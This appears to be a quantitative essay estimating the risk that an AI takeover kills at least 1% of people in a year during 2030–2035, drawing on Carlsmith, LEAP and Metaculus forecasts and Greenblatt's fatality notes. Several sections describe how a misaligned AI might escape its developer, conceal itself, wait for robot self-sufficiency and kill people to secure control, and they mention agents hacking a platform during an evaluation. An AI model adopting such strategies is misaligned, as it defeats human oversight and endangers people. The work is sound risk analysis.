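An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are four steps and two equally likely kinds of world. Each step has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one, so its average chance is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives a 6% chance that all four steps happen. The correct figure is half of 0.8⁴ plus half of 0.2⁴, or 21%. If the first three steps have happened, the world is almost certainly a careless one, so the fourth step has a chance of about 79%, rather than 50%.

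The superforecasters' answers may contain this error. Asked directly for the chance that all six steps would happen, they said 1%, five times the product of their medians. Dividing that 1% by their figures for steps 1 and 6 gives an m of about 3%. (Medians across a group don't have to multiply to the group's median anyway, so not all of the gap is a mistake.)

When Carlsmith posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, readers argued about its method of splitting the argument into steps. One thought 94% confidence that there would be no catastrophe was too high given the state of the world, and suspected that the method had caused it. Carlsmith replied that leaving an argument in one piece can hide how many things have to go wrong. He had also tried a version with only three steps, which again put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, though he admitted that by then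 he was used to thinking in six steps. Another reader, who had forecasting experience, said that good forecasters often break questions up because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

The chain can also miss routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith called his result a lower bound for this reason, and thought the missing routes might add a percentage point or two. One route that now looks more important is an AI starting to seek power while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, as in *AI 2027*. Step 4 leaves this out because it is about deployed systems.

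Step 2 needs updating as well. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that systems able to plan would not be very useful. Companies now sell AI agents on a large scale, so that doubt is mostly gone. Setting step 2 to 100% raises m from 8.3% to 10.4%.

### Why early arrival might be more dangerous

Carlsmith's steps cover all arrivals up to 2070, so they give an average m across those dates. He remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, which suggests he would have given a higher m for an AI arriving in 2028.

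*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research institute Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The later dates give people eight or eighteen more years to work on computer security, alignment and law. Forethought expects more money and staff to go into preventing an AI takeover in the later scenarios, and notes that the effective altruism community, which has funded much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year.

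This matters less over a few years than over decades. At those rates the community would grow 2.1-fold to 6-fold in eight years, but only 1.5-fold to 2.4-fold between 2027 and 2031. The AI companies' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous one, so an extra year of work just before that system arrives may be worth several earlier years.

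Experts expect legal restrictions on a similar schedule. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth survey of its LEAP panel, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. A government that has done this once is better placed to do it again, so an AI arriving in 2034 would probably face more resistance than one arriving in 2028. But a restriction on releases does little to stop an AI that is already working inside the company that built it.

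I think a faster takeoff, meaning less time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level, is a stronger reason than the extra years of research.

Forethought gives two causes. First, AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and software, the quickest of these, is likely to be automated first. Second, if each improvement is hard to find, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

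Takeoff speed affects steps 4 and 5, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. A fast takeoff leaves less time for this, and it turns a developer's lead of a few months into a much larger lead in ability. It also weakens one of the main safety methods, having a trusted weaker AI watch a stronger one, because this works badly if the stronger AI is far ahead.

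Racing could also make early arrival more dangerous. If a safer design costs more or performs worse, a developer that uses it falls behind less careful rivals. Companies in a close race will also reach powerful AI sooner, so an early date is a sign that they may have skimped on safety. But the race could be just as close in 2035, so this argument supports only a small difference between dates.

### Why late arrival might be more dangerous

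Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the safest combination is early arrival with a slow takeoff. One reason is spare computing power, or "hardware overhang". If developers discover how to build a dangerous AI only after huge numbers of chips already exist, they can run many copies at once or scale it up very quickly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists an overhang and war among the things that could increase the risk from AI.

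The argument works best for a ban on large training runs that doesn't limit chip production. When AI is late only because it is hard to build, companies use new chips as they get them, so little spare capacity builds up. Early arrival can also come with an overhang, because most of Anthropic's training runs in 2026 were far smaller than the largest that may soon be feasible. An AI that became dangerous in 2027 could therefore be scaled up a great deal.

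If AGI arrived early, it would also have fewer robots, automated factories and AI-controlled weapons to seize. It would need people to run power stations and repair data centres, so it would have to wait or persuade them to cooperate, which would give them more time to notice. This is a good argument for a longer delay between arrival and mass death, but a weaker one for a lower m(t), since the AI in *AI 2027* gets humans to build the robots. If the delay factor g already includes the wait, lowering m(t) for the same reason would count it twice. Forethought adds that a society with more experience of AI may be better at defending itself, and weakly expects the benefits of wider use to outweigh the risks.

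The number of developers also affects the risk. In the near future a handful of companies, mostly American, will lead the field, and many of their leaders take the risk seriously. A small group can agree to slow down more easily than a large one. Forethought thinks China has a substantial chance of leading by 2035 and an even chance by 2045, and a Chinese lead would make agreement harder. But having few developers helps only if they agree, and if AGI arrived in 2027 they would have very little time to do so. Having few developers also makes it easier for one company's AI to get far ahead of every system that might oppose it.

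Forethought finds another counterargument the most convincing. Today's AI learns first from a huge amount of human writing, so it has a good understanding of human values before developers try to train it to follow them. A system trained only to win strategy games would be much harder to align. An AI that arrives soon will probably be trained the way today's AI is, but one that arrives in 2040 might not be. Even so, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the note, concludes that takeover risk is quite likely lower if AI arrives later.

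### Evidence from 2026

Today's methods may not be unusually safe. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, so the newest models are a little closer to systems trained to win games. In February 2026, AI safety leaders disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in models trained this way, while others thought current models were misaligned enough to threaten humanity's survival if they were more capable.

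In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Step 4 leaves out this route to harm, which arises during testing rather than after deployment.

However, one would expect some hacking in a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is better evidence about how well companies contain their systems than about the goals a much more capable AI would have.

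The break-in justifies a somewhat higher m(t) for an AI that arrives in the next two or three years, because that AI will probably be trained in a similar way. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that arrives in 2035.

### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

The best numerical evidence on whether speed matters comes from LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked panellists how likely it was, in each of two scenarios, that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers.

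| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median forecast was a 15% chance by 2100 with rapid progress. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

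In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

None of the figures in the table is a value of m(t), because they include deaths from misuse and leave out takeovers that kill fewer people. More importantly, only part of the fivefold gap comes from late AI being safer once it exists. The rest arises because, if progress is slow until 2030, dangerous AI may come much later or not at all this century.

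A rough calculation can separate the two. If a dangerous AI is certain to arrive in the rapid scenario, the risk given arrival is 10%. In the slow scenario, the risk given arrival is 2% divided by the chance that such an AI arrives before 2100. If that chance is 80%, the risk is 2.5%, a quarter of the rapid figure. If it is 40%, the risk is 5%, or half. The date would make no difference only if that chance were 20%. In the previous survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, so the chance under slow progress is probably somewhat lower but well above 20%. This suggests that the median expert considers early AI two to four times as dangerous as late AI. The true ratio implied by the answers is probably nearer two, because a late AI has fewer years before 2100 in which to cause a catastrophe.

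The result also depends on how panellists understood "slow". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that LEAP's slowest scenario already described AGI or something very close to it. Panellists who read it that way would have expected a dangerous AI soon after 2030 in both cases, so more of the gap would reflect a real difference in danger.

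The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders offers weaker evidence. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between AGI date and risk estimate. Differences in dates therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared). With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

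A weak correlation can still imply a noticeable slope. Half of the dates fell within a five-year range, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and the risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Based on those figures, respondents whose date was five years later gave a risk about 8 percentage points lower on average.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

The organisers asked each person for one date and one risk, not for the risk at several dates, so the answers don't show that delaying AGI by five years would cut the risk by 8 points. Someone who thinks AI is easy to build and very hard to control will give an early date and a high risk, but might give the same high risk if asked about 2045.

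LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people about both scenarios, but its forecasts are still conditional rather than causal. They give the probability of one thing if another happens, which can differ from the effect of changing that other thing alone. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of forecasters who expect a weaker American economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. They might expect this because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republicans and continue into the following year, not because of Democratic policies.

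With AI, the ease of improving it could play the same part as the bad economy. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy world, AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 30% chance of taking over whenever it arrives. In the hard world, it has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 10% chance of taking over. Then:

- m(before 2030) = (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 26%
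- m(2030 or later) = (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 14%

AI that arrives early is nearly twice as dangerous as AI that arrives late. Delaying AI would not reduce the risk in either world, though, because an early date is only evidence that the world is the easy one.

Forecasters can get closer to a causal forecast by holding more things fixed, for example by asking about early and late arrival with the same takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI forecasters can make causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can check these forecasts by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on, which isn't possible for forecasts about AGI.

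The chain of probabilities should use the conditional figure, because m(t) in f(t) × m(t) must be the risk in the worlds where AI arrives in year t. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the causal figure, and should also consider McAleese's point that a delay leaves more time for other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

The distinction also matters when forecasters revise their dates. The AI 2027 team moved its dates earlier in November 2026 because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. Such a speedup is evidence for a fast takeoff as well as an early arrival, so it is a reason to raise m(t) itself. If a forecast moved earlier only because a company had bought more chips than expected, there would be less reason to change m(t).

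### Low, middle and high schedules

The following values of m are judgements based on the evidence above. Each level has a constant version, in which m is the same for every arrival date, and a falling version, in which m is lower for later dates.

| Level | Constant | Falling: arrival before 2030 | Falling: arrival in 2030–2035 | Falling: arrival later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
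| Middle | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| High | 40% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The low level follows the superforecasters' direct answer. The middle level is based on Carlsmith's estimate, with step 2 treated as certain and step 3 raised from 40% to 60%, close to the superforecasters' figure. This gives 1 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 15.6%. His own revised estimate implies slightly more. The high level is somewhat above the safety leaders' mean of 34%. That mean includes causes other than AI, which raises it, but also the possibility that AGI never arrives, which lowers it. Nine of the 59 leaders put the risk at 70% or more, so the high level is not an upper limit.

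In the falling versions, AI that arrives before 2030 is twice as dangerous as AI that arrives after the 2030–2035 window. That ratio is at the lower end of the range from LEAP, and the drop from 20% to 15% at the middle level is proportionally similar to the slope among the safety leaders. A steeper fall would be hard to defend, given the opposing arguments. The constant version is for readers who think those arguments roughly cancel out the case for early danger. A version that rises with later arrival would require a large hardware overhang or a much less safe kind of AI in later years, and there is little evidence for either.

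The level of m matters much more than whether it is constant or falling. The high level is about 13 times the low one, while the arrival date changes m by a factor of two at most.

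## Estimating whether and how soon a takeover kills 1% of people in a year

The schedules for m(t) give the chance of a takeover, but a takeover could kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. So the chain also includes q, the chance that a takeover includes a mass-casualty year, and g, the chance of each possible delay between the AI's arrival and that year. Estimates of both rest on arguments about what a powerful AI would want and what people could do about it.

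### Why a takeover might kill many people

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives three causes of death:

- Killing people could help the AI take control or keep it. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- An AI that expanded its industry very quickly could make the Earth unliveable, for example by overheating the oceans.
- The AI could want people dead, or want to alter them so much that it would amount to killing them.

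The table gives Greenblatt's guesses, assuming that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

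Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore about half of the people now alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

The takeover itself is the hardest cause to judge. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the question of why an AI would leave clever opponents behind it. One person who replied put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, not 99%. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, and points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Several readers answered that coup leaders spare people because they want a population to rule, which an AI wouldn't need.

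In the same discussion, Greenblatt argues more persuasively that killing people early in *AI 2027* would only have provoked a stronger response while the AI was quietly gaining power, and that killing them at the end made almost no difference to its control. An AI might also gain little by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. That difference would greatly change the number of deaths but not q, since both figures are far above 1%.

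### Why it might spare most of them

Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. If the AI could eventually use the resources of many galaxies, the delay would probably lose it far less than a billionth of them. A tiny preference for human survival could therefore be enough for it to spare people. The AI might get that preference from its training, or it might expect other civilisations to reward it for sparing humans. Some of these exchanges would be "acausal trade", in which two agents that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

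Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive of this kind and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, since, for instance, several AIs might be racing one another or a single AI might be too impatient to wait. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

Readers disputed the 85% figure. One compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might spend nothing on them if it had a better use for every galaxy. Greenblatt replied that caring can also mean being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms, and that few people would wipe out a planet to gain one more galaxy.

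Another reader put the chance that the AI cares about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if developers had managed to make it care, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing the 85% with that figure lowers the 70% to about 10%, and industrial expansion becomes deadly in most takeovers.

An AI could also want humanity to survive without wanting nearly everybody to survive. Greenblatt notes that an AI might destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters. If the shelters had room for only 95% of the population, the AI would kill the other 5%, which is five times the 1% threshold.

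In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan asked Lifland whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone, as in the scenario's deadly ending. Lifland put the chance below 50% and said that many of the scenario's authors had been close to 50% when they wrote it. Filan raised an argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that many different AIs would trade with one another and respect property rights, including those of humans, because an AI that robbed people for being obsolete would have to worry that a better AI would later do the same to it. Lifland answered that intelligence has limits, so an AI would eventually have no better successor to worry about. Assadi's argument is stronger if AI improves slowly and no single system gets far ahead.

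People could also survive by defending themselves. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve. In a discussion of the essay, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, one reader took it to conclude that even a superintelligence would be far from certain to kill most people, but disagreed because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than those under discussion. Better defences would also help little if the AI already ran them, as it does by 2029 in the scenario. Buterin thinks the objection gets stronger as timelines get longer, which is a reason to expect a somewhat lower q if AGI arrives late.

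### From death tolls to q

Neither of Greenblatt's main figures estimates q. The 25% covers only extinction, but a takeover that killed 2% of people within a few months would also include a mass-casualty year. The 25% also includes extinctions that take up to 300 years. If 8.3 billion people died at an even rate over 300 years, about 28 million would die each year, a third of the 83 million needed for a mass-casualty year. An AI could even cause extinction without any excess deaths by preventing births and waiting for people to die naturally.

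The other figure, half of all people, is an average. It could reflect either a 50% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that half of humanity dies. If the deaths came quickly, q would be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

The average does set a minimum, however. Let p be the chance that a takeover eventually kills at least 1% of people. Those takeovers can kill at most 100% of people, and the rest kill less than 1%. For the average to reach 50%:

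p × 100% + (1 − p) × 1% ≥ 50%

This requires p to be at least 49.5%. That figure isn't quite a minimum for q, because the deaths might be spread over several years. But an AI would have to take at least 50 years to kill half of humanity without causing a mass-casualty year, and at least ten years to kill a tenth, so slowness matters mostly for takeovers that kill just a few percent.

Greenblatt's guesses also suggest a central value for q. Suppose the takeover itself is equally likely to kill half of humanity or almost nobody, which matches the average of 25% killed. Industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, and a wish to kill has an 8% chance of doing so. If these causes are independent, the chance that none of them kills many people is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.92, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one does. Allowing for some cases where people die too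 slowly to reach 1% in a year lowers q to about 60%.

A reasonable range for the share of takeovers that pass the threshold is 30% to 90%. The 30% figure suits someone who expects most AIs to care about people or to have little reason to harm them. The 90% figure comes from a reader of Greenblatt's notes who expected 89% of people to die in a takeover. This reader thought humans would fight back if an AI began to wreck their environment, so the AI would either lose early or kill almost everyone to remove the threat. By the formula above, an 89% average requires about 89% of takeovers to pass the threshold.

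### Metaculus and the five years after AGI

will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, put that question to Metaculus forecasters. In late 2025 the community gave a 2% chance. By mid-2026, Metaculus showed 1%, from 168 forecasters.

Metaculus's 1% is far below Greenblatt's 25%, but Greenblatt's figure assumes that a takeover has happened, while the Metaculus question assumes only that AGI has arrived. Multiplying Greenblatt's 25% by the low value of m, 3%, gives a 0.8% chance of extinction after AGI. The middle value, 15%, gives 3.8%. Metaculus's 1% could therefore reflect a low chance of takeover, a belief that extinction would take longer than five years, or both. The forecasters also have no incentive to predict extinction, because no one could score their forecasts if it happened.

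Another question is how many people will be alive five years after AGI. The median forecast in mid-2026 was 8.79 billion, with quartiles of 8.4 and 9.28 billion. An older copy of the question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), gave a 3% chance of fewer than 5 billion people, which would be a disaster roughly forty times the size of the threshold. A mass-casualty year near the threshold would hardly affect the answer, since 83 million deaths is only a little more than one year's population growth. The question had only 28 forecasters in the older copy and 41 in 2026, so the figures deserve little weight.

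### Weaker AI and failed takeovers

An AI needs much less power to kill 1% of people than to rule the rest. The 1918 influenza killed close to 1% of people in a year, though no one designed or directed it.

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people if they take over, because they would be less able to guarantee victory without mass killing. One reader gave the example of an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole, which could face sabotage or a rival AI. Greenblatt adds that if many AIs go rogue in different situations, at least one is more likely to benefit from a huge number of deaths.

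Some AIs might also act before they are ready. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company, where it has far more computing power and can gain influence over the government. Escaping makes the most sense for an AI that can't pass its goals on to its successor, because it will soon be replaced and has little to lose from a risky attempt.

A takeover attempt could fail and still kill many people, but the chain leaves these deaths out. Carlsmith's steps allow a rough estimate of the omitted risk. At the middle level of m, there is a 39% chance (0.6 × 0.65) that AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage. Humanity keeps control in 60% of those cases, so the chance of a serious failed attempt is about 23%. If one in twenty of these attempts killed 1% of people within a year, they would add 1.2 percentage points to the risk, compared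 with 9 points from successful takeovers at the middle values of m and q.

The one-in-twenty figure is invented and could easily be too high. Causing a trillion dollars of damage is much easier than killing 83 million people, and a weak AI that depends on people for electricity has good reason to avoid causing chaos.

### Three intervals inside the delay

The time between an AI milestone and a mass-casualty year has three parts:

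- **Milestone to capability:** the time from the event in the timeline forecast to an AI able to take over.
- **Capability to takeover:** the time the AI then needs to gain control that humans can't reverse.
- **Takeover to deaths:** the time from that loss of control to the mass-casualty year.

In *AI 2027*, the first interval lasts nine months if the milestone is automated coding, and ends when superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The takeover follows almost at once, since the scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The deaths come two and a half years later. In the interview, Filan dates the takeover to 2030, when the AI reveals itself. That moves two and a half years from the last interval to the middle one without changing the total.

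**Milestone to capability.** In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), Metaculus forecasters estimated how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. Their median in mid-2026 was 28 months, with quartiles of 8 and 117 months. It had been 42 months in late 2024 and 33 months in October 2025. Lifland similarly estimates a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a 20% chance that it takes more than about ten years.

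These gaps apply only to forecasts of an early milestone. Adding 28 months to the Metaculus median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The two questions have different forecasters, and adding medians is only approximate, but Metaculus's general AI milestone evidently comes late enough that little or no time has to be added for capabilities to improve. For a forecast of automated coding, it might be necessary to add two years.

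The interval between an AI becoming capable of takeover and taking over could last only months. In December 2027 the AI in the scenario could plausibly launch a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it works through the government instead. Lifland also describes a faster plan, in which an escaped AI kills many people early and then makes deals with survivors whose help it needs. He thinks escape is usually the worse strategy, but it would leave almost no time between takeover and mass death. If Buterin is right that defences would improve, waiting would be worse for the AI than the scenario assumes, and it might act sooner.

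When people would die depends on why the AI kills them. An AI that kills people to win control would do so during the takeover. Deaths from industrial expansion come later, when the AI's factories have spread into places where people live.

### Why the AI in the scenario waits

Filan asked why a superintelligence would take more than two years to act. Lifland said the authors had no strong view about the exact number. The AI loses almost nothing by waiting, although an unexpected natural disaster is one of the few risks. It wants to be extremely sure that it can run its own power stations, chip factories and robots before it kills the people who run them now. Lifland admitted that it is slightly odd for the AI to be certain that humans won't regain control but unsure whether it could manage without them.

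The AI is waiting for what Cotra calls a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs and machines that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Until one exists, AI could not kill everybody without also destroying itself. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

The length of the wait could therefore depend on how fast factories produce robots. Suppose the AI needs 100 million more robots after the end of 2028, when the scenario's factories reach a million a month. It gets them by autumn 2031 if production doubles every year, or a year earlier if production doubles every six months.

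Other people expect robots to take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that robots need to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as clever, and that only the workers in a chip factory know much of what it takes to run it. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate the factories.

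But a mass-casualty year doesn't require self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. An AI that killed 1% of humanity would leave more than 8 billion alive, so it could in principle kill that many people long before it could do without humans. In practice, mass killing might cut off the power and supplies the AI depends on, and the survivors might stop cooperating. The need for self-sufficiency is therefore a strong reason to expect a delay before extinction, but a weaker reason to expect one before a mass-casualty year.

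### Delays to carry forward

The following delays run from the milestone in a timeline forecast to the mass-casualty year. They include all three intervals, so f(t) should not be shifted. The last column shows when the milestone has to arrive for the mass-casualty year to fall in 2030–2035.

| Delay | Where it fits | Arrival years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | The AI can already take over and kills people to do so | 2030 to 2034 |
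| 1 year | The AI improves quickly or needs some months to prepare | 2029 to 2033 |
| 2 years | The milestone comes early, or the AI builds up some industry first | 2028 to 2032 |
| 3 years | The AI waits until it can manage without people, as in *AI 2027* | 2027 to 2031 |

All four delays could be too short. In mid-2025, the Metaculus community gave a 12% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 50 years after weakly general AI. Forecasters on a related question estimated when the last human would die if AI causes extinction before 2300. Their median was February 2046, with quartiles of May 2033 and 2086. The last death could come long after the first mass-casualty year, but the dates suggest many forecasters expect a slow process. A patient AI that humans couldn't threaten might wait decades, especially if robots develop as slowly as Lee expects.

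A simple long-tailed version of g gives a 25% probability to each of these ranges of delay: less than one year, one to three years, three to ten years, and more than ten years. The boundaries are judgements, and their spread is similar to that of the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence. If an AI arrived on 1 January 2030 and went on to cause a mass-casualty year, the chance of that year falling inside the window would be 57% with this long-tailed version, compared with 100% with any of the four fixed delays.

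## Combining the estimates into a probability for 2030–2035

The chain of probabilities becomes much simpler if every AI waits the same number of years, L, and if m and q are the same for every arrival date. A mass-casualty year in the 2030–2035 window then requires an AI that arrived L years earlier. The chance of such an arrival is the difference between two points on the cumulative curve, so:

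P(window) = m × q × [F(2035 − L) − F(2030 − L)]

F(2035) is the value of F on 1 January 2035. With a two-year delay, for example, only AI that arrives from 2028 through 2032 counts.

### The Metaculus forecast, step by step

Metaculus forecasters gave quartiles of 26 March 2028, 8 November 2030 and October 2036 for general AI. Linear interpolation between these dates gives F for most of the years needed, but delays of two and three years also require F at the start of 2028 and 2027, which come before the first quartile. A simple assumption is that F was zero on 1 July 2026 and rises linearly to 25% on 26 March 2028, 634 days later.

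| 1 January | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7.3% | 21.6% | 32.3% | 41.9% | 50.6% | 54.9% | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.6% |

For a two-year delay, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The start of 2033 is 785 days after the median, and the third quartile is 2,154 days after it. That is 36.4% of the way, so F = 50% + 0.364 × 25% = 59.1%.
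2. The start of 2028 is 549 days into the 634-day rise to the first quartile, or 86.6% of the way, so F = 0.866 × 25% = 21.6%.
3. The difference is 37.5%.

The same steps give 26% with no delay, 31% with a one-year delay and 48% with a three-year delay. A longer delay raises the figure because the relevant arrivals fall in earlier years, and Metaculus forecasters give each of those years a higher chance of arrival. The three-year figure is the least certain because it depends on how much probability falls before 2027. Starting the line in late October 2026 instead of July raises that figure to 52%.

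The last step is to multiply by m × q, the chance that an AI, once it has arrived, takes over and causes a mass-casualty year. The low estimates (m = 3%, q = 30%) give 0.9%, and the middle ones (15% and 60%) give 9%. The high ones (40% and 90%) give 36%, or 30% if q is lowered to 75%. Round values of 1%, 10% and 30% cover most of this range. With a two-year delay, they give a probability of 0.37%, 3.7% or 11% for 2030–2035.

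The risk varies by year. With a two-year delay and an m × q of 10%, it is 1.1% in 2030, 1.0% in 2031, 0.9% in 2032, and 0.4% in both 2033 and 2034. Adding the calendar year 2035 therefore increases the total by about a ninth, compared with a fifth if the risk were constant.

### Two other arrival forecasts

The LEAP experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by mid-2039. The calculation for 2030–2035 depends on the shape of the curve before that date, which the panel did not publish. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses a similar problem with a large survey of AI researchers, each of whom gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

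The main calculation for LEAP uses a straight line from zero on 1 May 2026 to 20% on 1 July 2039. F then rises by 1.5 percentage points a year, or 7.6 points in any five-year period, so the delay doesn't change the window's figure. With a lognormal curve, which rises slowly at first, the figure falls from 9% with no delay to 4% with a three-year delay, because the curve is getting steeper and earlier years have less probability. With Metaculus, a delay raises the figure instead.

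The short forecast follows the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. It uses the middle of that range. Everything after 2027 is an assumption, chosen to match the wider of the two curves fitted to that forecast earlier:

| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | Later or never |
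|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast | 50% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Someone who expects powerful AI soon can still reasonably give some probability to it arriving much later. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it would be surprising but not shocking if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### Results for the three forecasts

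The next table combines each forecast with the four fixed delays and with the long-tailed delay. The three middle columns split the arrival probability by when a mass-casualty year would happen if the AI caused one. The last three columns multiply the 2030–2035 figure by m × q. "Later or never" includes the chance that no such AI ever arrives.

| Forecast | Delay | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later or never | Window risk, m × q = 1% | 10% | 30% |
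|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | None | 42% | 26% | 32% | 0.26% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| | 1 year | 32% | 31% | 37% | 0.31% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| | 2 years | 22% | 37% | 41% | 0.37% | 3.7% | 11% |
| | 3 years | 7% | 48% | 45% | 0.48% | 4.8% | 14% |
| | Long-tailed | 15% | 23% | 62% | 0.23% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| LEAP experts | None | 6% | 8% | 87% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| | 1 year | 4% | 8% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
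| | 2 years | 3% | 8% | 90% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| | 3 years | 1% | 8% | 91% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| | Long-tailed | 2% | 5% | 93% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Short | None | 74% | 15% | 11% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| | 1 year | 66% | 22% | 12% | 0.22% | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| | 2 years | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0.36% | 3.6% | 11% |
| | 3 years | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83% | 8.3% | 25% |
| | Long-tailed | 28% | 27% | 45% | 0.27% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

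(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

With a two-year delay, Metaculus and the short forecast give almost the same risk for 2030–2035, although their medians are nearly three years apart. For the years before 2030, the short forecast gives more than twice the risk that Metaculus does, so someone who looks only at 2030–2035 could wrongly conclude that the two forecasts agree.

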